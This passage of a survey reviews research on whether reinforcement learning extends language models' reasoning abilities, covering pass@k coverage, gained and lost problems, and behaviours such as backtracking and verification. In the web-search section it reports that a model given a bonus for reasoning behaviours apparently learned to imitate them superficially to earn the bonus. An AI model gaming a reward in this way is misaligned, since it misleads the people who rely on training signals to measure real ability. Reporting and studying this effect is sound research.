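Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that a model could occasionally guess without any working, which left 18 of the 30. Of the hardest problems that the base model still solved, five of six had a sound solution, excluding one unclear case, compared with four of six for the RL-trained model. Six problems are a very small sample, but the curves for the 18 problems still crossed,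 so guessing cannot fully explain the crossing.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used their own metric, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written working, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, and had a separate eight-billion-parameter language model judge each response several times.

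On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model, as in the earlier work. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the answers. On two easier benchmarks, the base model could already solve the problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. RL did not improve results on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

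The result for AIME depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues inspected cases where a model had found the right answer but the judge rejected all of its reasoning, and agreed with the rejections. But a small judge might still be more likely to approve the tidy working that RL tends to produce. RL also leaves some bad reasoning. In their own training run, typically only about 70% of the correct answers came with correct reasoning on problems the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time.

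Guessing can hardly matter for code, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Yet the two groups' results on code differ even with ordinary pass@k. Wen and colleagues found that the RL-trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting checkpoint on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1, which started from the same checkpoint, also stayed ahead on the latest version they tested, because of its results on medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had tested different models, trained on different data, so it may well be that only some training runs extend what a model can do in code.

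### Longer training, and which problems are gained and lost

Another possible weakness of the early evidence was that the RL runs were too short and too narrow. ProRL (2025), a training recipe from researchers at Nvidia, responded to this concern. It starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and its second version trains for 3,000 steps on a mixture of tasks. To keep the model exploring, it uses a modified clipping rule and periodically resets the reference copy in the KL penalty, so that the penalty stops pulling the model back towards its starting point. ProRL reports that the trained model could solve problems that the starting checkpoint could not, particularly puzzles that the checkpoint was bad at.

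Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. They sorted the problems by which model had solved them at least once, because a single pass@k score cannot distinguish a model that gains and loses nothing from one that gains and loses ten problems. These are their totals for six RL-trained models:

| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
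|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some changes of this kind would occur even if RL had no effect, since a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of samples and miss it in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The difference between gains and losses is small enough to be chance for Phi-4 but far too large for ProRL.

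The losses outnumber the gains partly because the starting checkpoint had solved 2,563 of the problems and failed only 841. The second version of ProRL failed 6.8% of the problems the checkpoint had solved and solved 5.7% of those it had failed. Long training therefore made some new problems solvable, though fewer than it made unsolvable.

Most of the gains (39 of 48) were outside mathematics. On a few puzzle tasks, including a version of graph colouring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Elsewhere, its lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew. On another graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and the starting checkpoint solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt and the starting checkpoint solved 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL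 had solved 30% and the checkpoint 40%.

Training for longer does not reliably help. Wu and colleagues also tested a model at intervals during training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, allowing 256 attempts per problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300 it had gained only 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose above its starting level partway through training but ended below it. DAPO lacks some of ProRL's measures to preserve exploration, so long training could still work with the right recipe. Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The companies whose systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026 have not disclosed how they trained them, so it remains unknown whether RL made new problems solvable for those systems.

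Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, an RL method, on the same problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more problems with one attempt each (40.8% against 36.0%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). The base model solved 63.2% with 256 attempts, so SFT increased the share of problems it could solve and DAPO reduced it. SFT did not reduce the total number of problems solved on any of six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four.

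High token entropy, or average uncertainty about the next token, does not guarantee that a model is still exploring different solutions, so tracking it may not reveal a loss of coverage early. Wu and colleagues compared it with answer entropy, which measures how widely 32 final answers to the same problem vary. In ProRL, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model varied its wording more but settled more often on the same answer. A fall in answer entropy is not bad in itself, because a model that always answers correctly has an answer entropy of zero.

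### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also fail a problem because it reaches the limit on response length before it finishes. RL with such a limit gives no reward for an unfinished answer, so it may teach a model to finish within the limit, which will look like better reasoning on a test with a similar limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from others in 20 released RL-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which started from models that already wrote long reasoning.

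For a given token limit,

pass@1 = (share of responses that finish) × (share of finished responses that are correct).

Suppose RL raises the share of responses that finish from 60% to 80%, and the accuracy of finished responses from 50% to 55%. Pass@1 then rises from 30% to 44%. Yang would attribute 0.2 × 0.55 = 11 points of this gain to finishing and 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 points to reliability.

Yang calculates a third part, reach, separately. It starts with the RL-trained model's score on problems where the starting checkpoint finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. To correct for luck, Yang subtracts the starting checkpoint's score on problems that the RL-trained model failed in the same way. Both scores are divided by the total number of problems.

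With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the combined changes in finishing and reliability. Raising the token limit often improved the starting checkpoints' scores as much as RL did. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the checkpoints averaged 44% at that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens, while the RL-trained models scored 68% at the lower limit. On problems selected in the same way at 8,000 tokens, a higher limit raised the checkpoints' average from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the RL-trained models.

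When the limit let the starting checkpoint finish nearly every time, most of the gain came from reliability. In all 16 models where this was the case, reliability on physics problems rose, by 3.2 points on average. Yang had a language model look for the decisive step in the RL-trained models' correct solutions to 40 problems that the starting checkpoints solved only occasionally. Twelve of the wins came from differences in answer format or grading. In the other problems, the language model found 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting checkpoint's own attempts. For 17 of them, the step appeared even in wrong attempts, which failed to carry it through.

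Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases where only the RL-trained model had solved a physics problem. Yang gave the starting checkpoint another 56 attempts in each of 121 cases, and it solved 87. After fresh samples and a check for answers that differed only in form, three cases remained as wins for the RL-trained model. Two more came from the other 23 cases, which Yang read but did not resample. In total, 5 of the 144 cases were genuine wins, two of them by ProRL.

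These figures depend on a strict definition of reach. If the starting checkpoint never solved a problem but left even one attempt unfinished, Yang counts the gain as finishing or reliability. Such problems account for between a tenth and a third of the total gain, and with more space the starting checkpoints solved fewer than half of the ones that RL got right. Counting all such problems as unsolved would raise ProRL's reach to 6.7 points at its training limit. The main physics set is also a poor test for new abilities, because it includes only problems that another model could sometimes solve. But even on a harder set without this filter, reach was at most 1.8 points.

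### Choosing the training problems

Most of these models were trained on ordinary collections of problems. If nearly all the problems in a collection are either too easy or impossible for the model, a lack of new abilities may be due more to the choice of problems than to a limit of RL.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, chose problems to suit each model. They first gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to measure how many it needed to find a solution. They then picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it just failed to solve. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems. They trained the weaker model on those solutions with SFT, then on a wider range of problems with GRPO. They ran this process three times, taking new measurements each time.

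Training with the curriculum raised mean pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting checkpoints had failed 538 problems, counted separately for each model. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these and failed only 38 that they had solved before. Wu and colleagues found the reverse for ProRL, where losses outnumbered gains.

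This gain came with a teacher's help, so, like the results from Zhu and Han's hints, it is not evidence about unaided RL. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256, yet Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. Something in the test, perhaps the prompt or the token limit, probably lowered its scores, and some of the improvement may come from overcoming that obstacle. Yang's results are more modest for two other recipes, which put hints or partial solutions in the training prompts. These recipes had the highest reach on the harder physics set, but it was still less than two points.

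Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*, with no teacher. Their task is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured symbols on a tape. They designed new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining. The main experiment uses one family of puzzles, in which the machine must accept a tape only if it contains a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

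GRPO with the usual reward, given only for fully correct programs, did not improve the model. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stopped, still writing a fully correct program less than once in 10,000 attempts. They then went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

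The partial credit seems to have made rare successes possible, which was all that ordinary RL needed. Each step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total, so even at one success in 10,000 rollouts, a correct program would turn up about every 13 steps. Because of the long wait before the sudden rise, a researcher who stopped the run after 300 steps would have concluded that RL had failed.

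This result shows that RL can take a model beyond what its starting checkpoint can find in a realistic number of attempts. Such gains are not necessarily easy to get on other tasks, because partial correctness is simple to measure in a program, but a mathematics problem with a single final answer offers no such intermediate reward. The controlled experiments on component skills, discussed later, also show RL building solutions that the starting checkpoint lacked.

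### How forgetting can hide gains

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to explain in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* why RL seems to extend a model's abilities in some experiments and reduce them in others. Primacy bias is a neural network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. On their account, RL on a mixture of problems mostly improves performance on the easy ones, because the model can solve these with small adjustments to what it already knows. Hard problems require larger changes, which do more to extend the model's abilities but can also make it forget how to solve easier problems. Total pass@k may then fall even though the model has learned something new.

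They tested the idea on handwritten digit recognition, where they could control both the pretraining and the RL. In the main comparison, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often in pretraining as the rarest. They then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. RL that favoured the common digits reduced pass@k, and so did RL on all digits equally. RL that favoured the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started RL without pretraining showed no such loss of coverage.

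This demonstrates forgetting well but is a poor model of exploration. An untrained network that guesses at random among ten digits earns a reward one time in ten, whereas an untrained language model would practically never write a correct proof. Pretraining may reduce a language model's flexibility, but without it RL would have almost nothing to reward.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. Training on a mix of easy and hard problems favoured the easy ones. Training on hard problems brought smaller average gains but made more new problems solvable, until prolonged training began to damage performance on easy ones. This would explain why ProRL gained most on unfamiliar puzzles, where the starting checkpoint had little ability to lose, and why long training tends to reduce coverage in mathematics.

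*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports the point about hidden gains. After each pass through the training data, the researchers retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, but the trained model failed a growing number of the problems that the base model had solved, so the total number solved hid the improvement. Part of the apparent gain is probably luck, since a base model with a 0.4% success rate on a problem has a 36% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

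Luck is a less plausible explanation for the results on unfamiliar tasks. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tests a vision-language model on finding paths through mazes. The base model never solved mazes with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts. After RL, the model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. By the usual bound, 512 failures on a maze are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6%, so RL may have started from solutions that the base model could very occasionally produce. Even then, a rise to 10% would let a group of 16 rollouts solve, four times out of five, a maze that most training runs would otherwise never solve.

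## Reasoning behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining

Pass@k shows which problems a checkpoint can solve, but not how it solves them. In March 2025, Gandhi and colleagues proposed that a checkpoint's reasoning behaviours determine how much it gains from RL.

### Four behaviours on one puzzle

Gandhi and colleagues chose four behaviours that depart from straight-line reasoning and are easy to spot in a model's output. All four can appear in one attempt to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

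| Behaviour | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | Working from the goal back towards the starting point | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into intermediate steps | "First, I'll make a small number from 25 and 30. That gives 5." |
| Verification | Checking an intermediate result | "5 × 3 is 15, which is not 8." |
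| Backtracking | Abandoning an approach that has failed | "Multiplying doesn't work, so I'll go back to 5 and add 3." |

The attempt ends with 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32.

Which behaviours belong on this list is debatable. Backward chaining can govern an entire solution, so it is as much a strategy as a behaviour. *ExpRL* (2026) labels overall approaches, such as casework or proof by contradiction, separately from moves such as verification and backtracking. Some of the behaviours are also much more common than others. According to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), most recent models set subgoals when they reason in writing, whereas verification and backtracking are more typical of models like DeepSeek-R1 that write long reasoning.

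### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

Gandhi and colleagues trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with PPO for 250 steps, drawing four rollouts per puzzle. Half the puzzles had three starting numbers and half had four. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. By step 250, its accuracy was about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

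GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then counted the behaviours in each model's responses. Qwen verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama did little of either throughout training. Before any RL, Qwen already used all four behaviours far more than Llama-3.2-3B, and also more than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times Qwen's size. The larger Llama used most of them more often than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked, so scale alone doesn't seem to produce backtracking.

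Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but late in training it stopped verifying in words and listed one attempt after another until one worked. A count of explicit verification would then fall even though the model was still testing candidates, because behaviour counts depend on how a model writes as well as how it searches. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a similar case from another group's RL run, where the model corrected itself without writing "wait".

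Qwen and Llama also differ in pretraining data, vocabulary and much else, so this comparison can't show that the behaviours caused the difference in learning. To test that, Gandhi and colleagues changed the behaviours and kept the RL the same.

### Adding behaviours before RL

Priming was a short round of SFT before RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to 1,200 Countdown puzzles for each of five sets of examples, and 1,000 from each set were used for training. One set contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and the last contained all four behaviours. Each prompt included an instruction to avoid any behaviour that did not belong in the set.

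Both models improved substantially during RL after priming with any of the five sets, and Llama now matched or exceeded the original Qwen. When the examples had shown all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more common during RL, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Each of the latter two persisted when the examples had paired it with backtracking alone. They may have declined because they are useful but not necessary in a game with so few numbers, where a model can get far by trying combinations and rejecting the bad ones.

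All five sets included backtracking, so the experiment shows that backtracking is enough, but not whether any of the other three behaviours would have helped by itself.

Priming also makes responses longer, which gives a model more computation before it answers. To check whether this explained the gain, Gandhi and colleagues primed models with two sets of examples that contained no reasoning. One set left the reasoning section empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to the same length as in the examples with all four behaviours. After RL, Llama reached only about 30–35% with either set, roughly the same as without priming, so neither the extra length nor the fine-tuning itself explains the gain. The empty examples also showed the effect of removing the behaviours, because Qwen stopped exploring those it had used before and did worse.

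Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether the example solutions had to be correct. Claude had not solved every puzzle, so they could build a set that showed all four behaviours but contained only wrong solutions. Llama learned just as well from this set as from the one with correct solutions. RL itself rewards correct answers, so the examples only need to give the model a way of working that sometimes leads to one.

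All of these examples came from Countdown, so priming might still have taught Llama something specific to the game. The last experiment used general mathematical text. A sample of 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, contained little verification or backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues selected OpenWebMath documents that did show the behaviours and a control set that showed almost none. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions with reasoning and answers, giving 8.3 million tokens each. They then continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other and ran RL on Countdown. Llama did about as well as Qwen after training on the behaviour-rich text, but improved much less after training on the control text.

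### How strong the causal evidence is

Gandhi and colleagues call the behaviours a causal factor in self-improvement, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim without restricting it to Countdown. The case is good for Countdown, because the same model went through the same RL and only the text it was trained on beforehand differed. Something in that text must have caused the gain, but it is harder to say what.

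The filler controls are weaker than they look because they remove all reasoning, including ordinary arithmetic. A fairer control would use direct solutions with none of the four behaviours. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, using Countdown solutions written by a search program. After SFT on direct solutions and then RL, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 37.6% of the puzzles. It solved 63.0% when each SFT example instead included one wrong turn and a return. This strongly supports backtracking in particular. It also answers the objection that Llama was merely imitating Claude, because the examples contained no prose from a stronger language model.

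The pretraining experiment has a similar weakness. Both sets were mathematical and Qwen-2.5-32B had rewritten both, so neither the subject nor Qwen's style can explain the result. But Qwen was instructed to include the behaviours only in the behaviour-rich set. Pages that show someone checking and revising their work may also contain better explanations.

Llama can also benefit from continued pretraining on mathematical text. When Liu and colleagues ran RL on Llama-3.2-3B for mathematics, its average score on five benchmarks rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After continued pretraining on FineMath, RL raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%. Gandhi and colleagues found that the behaviours are rare in FineMath, so much of this benefit probably came from mathematical knowledge, which Countdown hardly requires.

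Gandhi and colleagues' claim that the behaviours are necessary is too strong in general. Llama reached 30% on Countdown while showing little sign of them, and on the backwards-spelling task that Agashe and colleagues used, a closely related model improved more than its Qwen counterpart. When a task has a direct procedure, there may be little to search for and so less reason to backtrack.

### "Aha moments" before RL

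If RL mostly amplifies existing behaviours, base models should already show them. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero suggested otherwise. It described a now-famous "aha moment" during RL, when the model seemed to discover how to stop and reconsider its own work.

Liu and colleagues looked for self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the checkpoint from which R1-Zero's training began. They gave it 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and it reflected on its own working in a fair number of responses. One response includes the line "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, also showed some self-reflection. R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, so RL increased the frequency of a behaviour that was already present.

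Searching for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again" proved an unreliable way to measure reflection, since a response can say "increase k and check again" simply as part of a method. The search also had to leave out "wait", which produced too many false matches. Llama often writes "think again", while Qwen2.5 more often uses expressions such as "double-check", so a short list of phrases can bias comparisons between model families.

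Liu and colleagues therefore combined the search with judgements by GPT-4o-mini, which made different mistakes. One problem asked for the largest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The model tried 496, found that it was not divisible by 3, and then tried 492. GPT-4o-mini labelled this response as self-reflection, but Liu and colleagues disagreed. Under Gandhi and colleagues' definitions, it would plausibly count as verification. Frequencies from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they seem to describe the same behaviour.

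Reflection in a finished model is also a poor indicator of whether its answer is right. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection may still help, because a model may reflect most when its attempt is already going wrong. The result is also compatible with the priming experiments, which concern learning, because a habit of trying again can produce the first rare successes that RL needs even if it later stops improving accuracy.

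### Behaviours in web search

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) is the closest test outside puzzles and mathematics. It studies models that answer a question by running a series of web searches. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model than those trained in the study, compared its own successful searches with failed ones by Qwen3-1.7B on 500 questions. The comparison identified four behaviours: checking information across sources, judging which sources are reliable, changing the search in response to results, and recovering from mistakes.

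Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on different selections of Gemini's searches, with the same number of search steps in each, and ran GRPO. A language model judged the final answers, so the reward was less strict than a program's check. These are average scores on three web benchmarks:

| Examples used for SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Random selection | 12.5% | 18.4% |
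| Correct answers only | 12.6% | 20.0% |
| All four behaviours, answers mixed | 11.8% | 22.3% |
| All four behaviours, all answers correct | 11.3% | 23.6% |
| All four behaviours, all answers wrong | 9.3% | 23.5% |

Selecting SFT examples for correct answers gave the highest score after SFT, but selecting them for behaviours gave a higher score after RL. As in Countdown, examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones. The mixed set scored about a point lower than either, which is hard to explain unless differences of that size are mostly noise.

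Fine-tuning on random examples of Gemini's searches added 4.5 points to the final score, more than half of the total gain. Selecting examples for the behaviours added another 3.9 points. Some of that second gain may be due to persistence, since the examples with all four behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 4.6 for the random ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed a similar pattern, scoring 14.5% with RL alone, 17.2% after random examples and 19.9% after examples with the behaviours. In a smaller experiment, Qwen scored 17.4% after examples selected only for checking information and 19.7% after examples with all four behaviours.

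Unlike in Countdown, RL without priming made most of the behaviours rarer. Qwen3-1.7B recovered from mistakes in 39.7% of its searches before RL and 11.2% afterwards. A behaviour in the starting checkpoint can therefore disappear if it does not contribute enough to the successes that RL happens to sample.

Jin and colleagues also tried to keep the behaviours by adding a bonus of 0.1 for each one in a search. Error recovery rose to 86.5%, but accuracy on GAIA, one of the three benchmarks, was 7.8%, compared with 16.3% under the ordinary reward. They suspect that the model learned to imitate the behaviours superficially to earn the bonus. If so, a high behaviour count is poor evidence of a good prior when training has rewarded the behaviours.

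### Larger models and harder mathematics

For larger models, the evidence is mostly descriptive. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, ran RL on a model with 15 billion parameters whose developers had already trained it on written reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 73.3% to 78.3%. GPT-5.4 divided its responses into steps and gave each step one label:

| Type of step | Before RL | After RL |
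|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Subgoal setting | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Backward chaining | about 0% | 1.0% |
| Repetition and filler | 21.4% | 14.2% |

The rise in backtracking is smaller than it appears, because removing that much filler would by itself have raised backtracking's share to about 6.1%. Verification increased by more than the removal of filler can explain. Backward chaining remained too rare to draw any conclusion. Pardinas and colleagues did not vary the behaviours before RL, and they acknowledge that the figures do not establish a cause.

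In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assessed how much each of six behaviours contributed to solving mathematics and science problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve only after RL. Verification, backtracking and backward chaining contributed very little.

Another of their experiments suggests a reason. The RL-trained model still failed about 29% of its training problems in all four attempts. When they told it that its solution was wrong and asked for a new one, it fixed only 7% of these problems. Giving it the correct final answer as well made no difference. It fixed 55% when given a step-by-step critique written by a model. Detecting that a solution is wrong doesn't help a model much if it can't find the mistake. In Countdown, a model can immediately check that 15 is not 8 and has only a few other operations to try, so backtracking is unusually useful there.

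The behaviours may still have helped earlier in training, by producing successes that the model later reached more directly. Counting them in visible text would also miss silent checking of the kind Qwen developed. Even so, the Countdown results are a poor guide to how much backtracking would help on difficult mathematics.

### When wrong reasoning is good enough

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that behaviours matter more than correct solutions. Cai, Wang and colleagues tested the role of correctness on eight kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, geometry and logic problems. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on each task and sorted the resulting solutions into right and wrong. They then went back to the original model, fine-tuned it on one group or the other, and ran RL again. Wrong solutions had much the same effect as right ones on every task that allowed a comparison, except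 a logic puzzle about statements that refer to each other. (Sudoku had no correct solutions to compare.)

The solutions to most of these tasks contained no backtracking, so the benefit of the wrong solutions cannot depend on the behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues studied. Cai, Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples provide a form of working that RL can then correct.

Form alone is not enough, however. They also took their best examples with backtracking and paired each problem with the solution to a different one. This kept the format and the backtracking, but the working no longer related to the question. RL then barely improved the model. The reward stalled at a negligible level after 60 to 80 updates on both Countdown and ARC 1D, where the task is to find the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells. By contrast, when these experiments use a "wrong" solution to the right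 problem, "wrong" means only that the final answer is wrong. The solution still uses the right numbers and usually contains many valid steps.

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, asked a related question about rationales, the worked explanations that human experts write for SFT. In their main task, a model decides whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. For example, a table and a paragraph in one annual report both give 1,257,674 treasury shares. The procedure is always the same: find each number, work out what it describes, match the names and dates, and decide.

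Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on human rationales and then ran RL on 100,000 questions with answers but no explanations. The scores are F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches the model finds. With 10,000 rationales, the model reached 59.4% on annual reports after fine-tuning and 83.2% after RL. With only 1,000, it reached 49.1% after fine-tuning but 82.3% after RL, so RL almost closed the gap. When they had GPT-4.1 introduce errors into a quarter of the 1,000 rationales, the final score was 82.6%. RL without any rationales reached 77.1%.

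These results show that the model needs few rationales and tolerates some errors in them, but they don't show that the pattern is what matters. Another comparison tests this more directly. Pang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write 1,000 rationales, guided by a description of the four steps and two human examples. After SFT on these and RL, the smaller model scored 83.6%, slightly better than with ten times as many human rationales. With the large model's unguided reasoning instead, it scored 79.4%. Qwen3-235B wrote both sets, so the difference comes from how it set out the reasoning, although the guided rationales were also shorter and less cluttered.

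The useful pattern here is a procedure for one task rather than a general habit of checking and starting over. Pang and colleagues also looked for the words in each response where a different choice would have changed the final answer. These were often words about the task, such as "different" or "annual", in the model trained with SFT and RL, but were more often general connectives such as "but", "if" and "because" in the model trained with RL alone.

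Pang and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks where the same steps work every time. They exclude varied mathematics, competitive programming and planning, where a model has to choose an approach for each problem.

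## How much backtracking to teach before RL

On Countdown, adding one wrong turn to each SFT example raised Llama's score after RL by 25 points. Adding more might raise it further, but a long search uses tokens that could go to several fresh attempts, and a model that imitates the search learns the mistakes as well as the recoveries.

### Writing a search as text

A program can solve Countdown by combining two of the numbers, replacing them with the result, and repeating until one number is left. Depth-first search follows one sequence of choices to its end. If the result is wrong, it goes back to the most recent step with an untried option. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) turned such searches into training text by listing the steps in the order the program took them.

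Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, also made a direct solution from each successful search by cutting out everything except the path to the answer. In this example, the player has to make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22:

| Numbers left | Search trace | Direct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 11, 78, 22 | 96 − 78 = 18 | 96 − 78 = 18 |
| 11, 22, 18 | 22 − 11 = 11 | |
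| 18, 11 | 18 − 11 = 7, wrong | |
| 18, 11 | 18 + 11 = 29, wrong | |
| 11, 22, 18 | Go back; 18 − 11 = 7 | |
| 22, 7 | 22 − 7 = 15, wrong | |
| 22, 7 | 22 + 7 = 29, wrong | |
| 11, 22, 18 | Go back; 22 ÷ 11 = 2 | 22 ÷ 11 = 2 |
| 18, 2 | 18 − 2 = 16, correct | 18 − 2 = 16, correct |

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained one small model from scratch on search traces and another on direct solutions. Only about 57% of the searches reached their target, yet the model trained on them solved 51.3% of new puzzles, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on direct solutions. However, each model gave one response per puzzle, and a search trace can test many combinations in one response, while a direct solution tests only one.

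### Choosing the number of wrong turns

The examples that Cai, Wang and colleagues used for priming are not real searches. A solver first found the answer, and they then inserted a fixed number of wrong turns on the way to it. One example makes 124 from 47, 27, 10 and 76. It gets to 200, subtracts 47, observes that 153 is wrong, goes back and subtracts 76 instead. (The wrong turn breaks the rules, because the example has already used the 47.)

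In one set of experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was primed on examples containing different numbers of backtracks, then trained with RL on Countdown, Sudoku and ARC 1D, a set of puzzles about rows of coloured cells. The Countdown puzzles had four to six numbers, and the Sudoku boards had 30 to 60 empty cells.

| Task | Before training | RL alone | Direct solutions, then RL | Best number of backtracks, then RL |
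|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC 1D | 1.8% | 23.4% | 90.8% | 90.8% (none) |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 47.9% | 38.9% | 69.7% (one) |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 28.9% (five) |

Sudoku shows most clearly what happens when a model starts with no successes. The reward was 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for the right answer. RL without priming stalled at 0.1, so the model had learned only the format.

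On ARC 1D, accuracy fell as the number of backtracks rose. Most of the gain came from the direct solutions, probably because a program with hand-written transformation rules had produced them, so they showed the model which rules to try. On Countdown, training on direct solutions before RL gave worse results than RL alone, possibly because it suppressed the trial and error that the model would otherwise have used.

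Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking, but they base this on only three tasks, and their ranking of those tasks by difficulty is debatable. They treat ARC 1D as the easiest, but RL alone worked better on Countdown. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, also did better on Countdown, solving 51.5% of the puzzles compared with 24.0% for ARC 1D. The Sudoku results don't change smoothly with the number of backtracks, since training broke down with one backtrack and with ten.

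Response lengths suggest that the models used the backtracking examples differently on the two tasks. On Countdown, a one-backtrack example takes well under 200 tokens, but the model primed with such examples wrote 796 tokens on average. It had apparently learned to backtrack repeatedly until something worked. On ARC 1D, responses averaged 270 tokens with no backtracks in the examples and grew by about 200 tokens for each backtrack added. The model may have been copying the wrong attempts as part of the expected answer, which would explain why backtracking examples hurt performance on this task.

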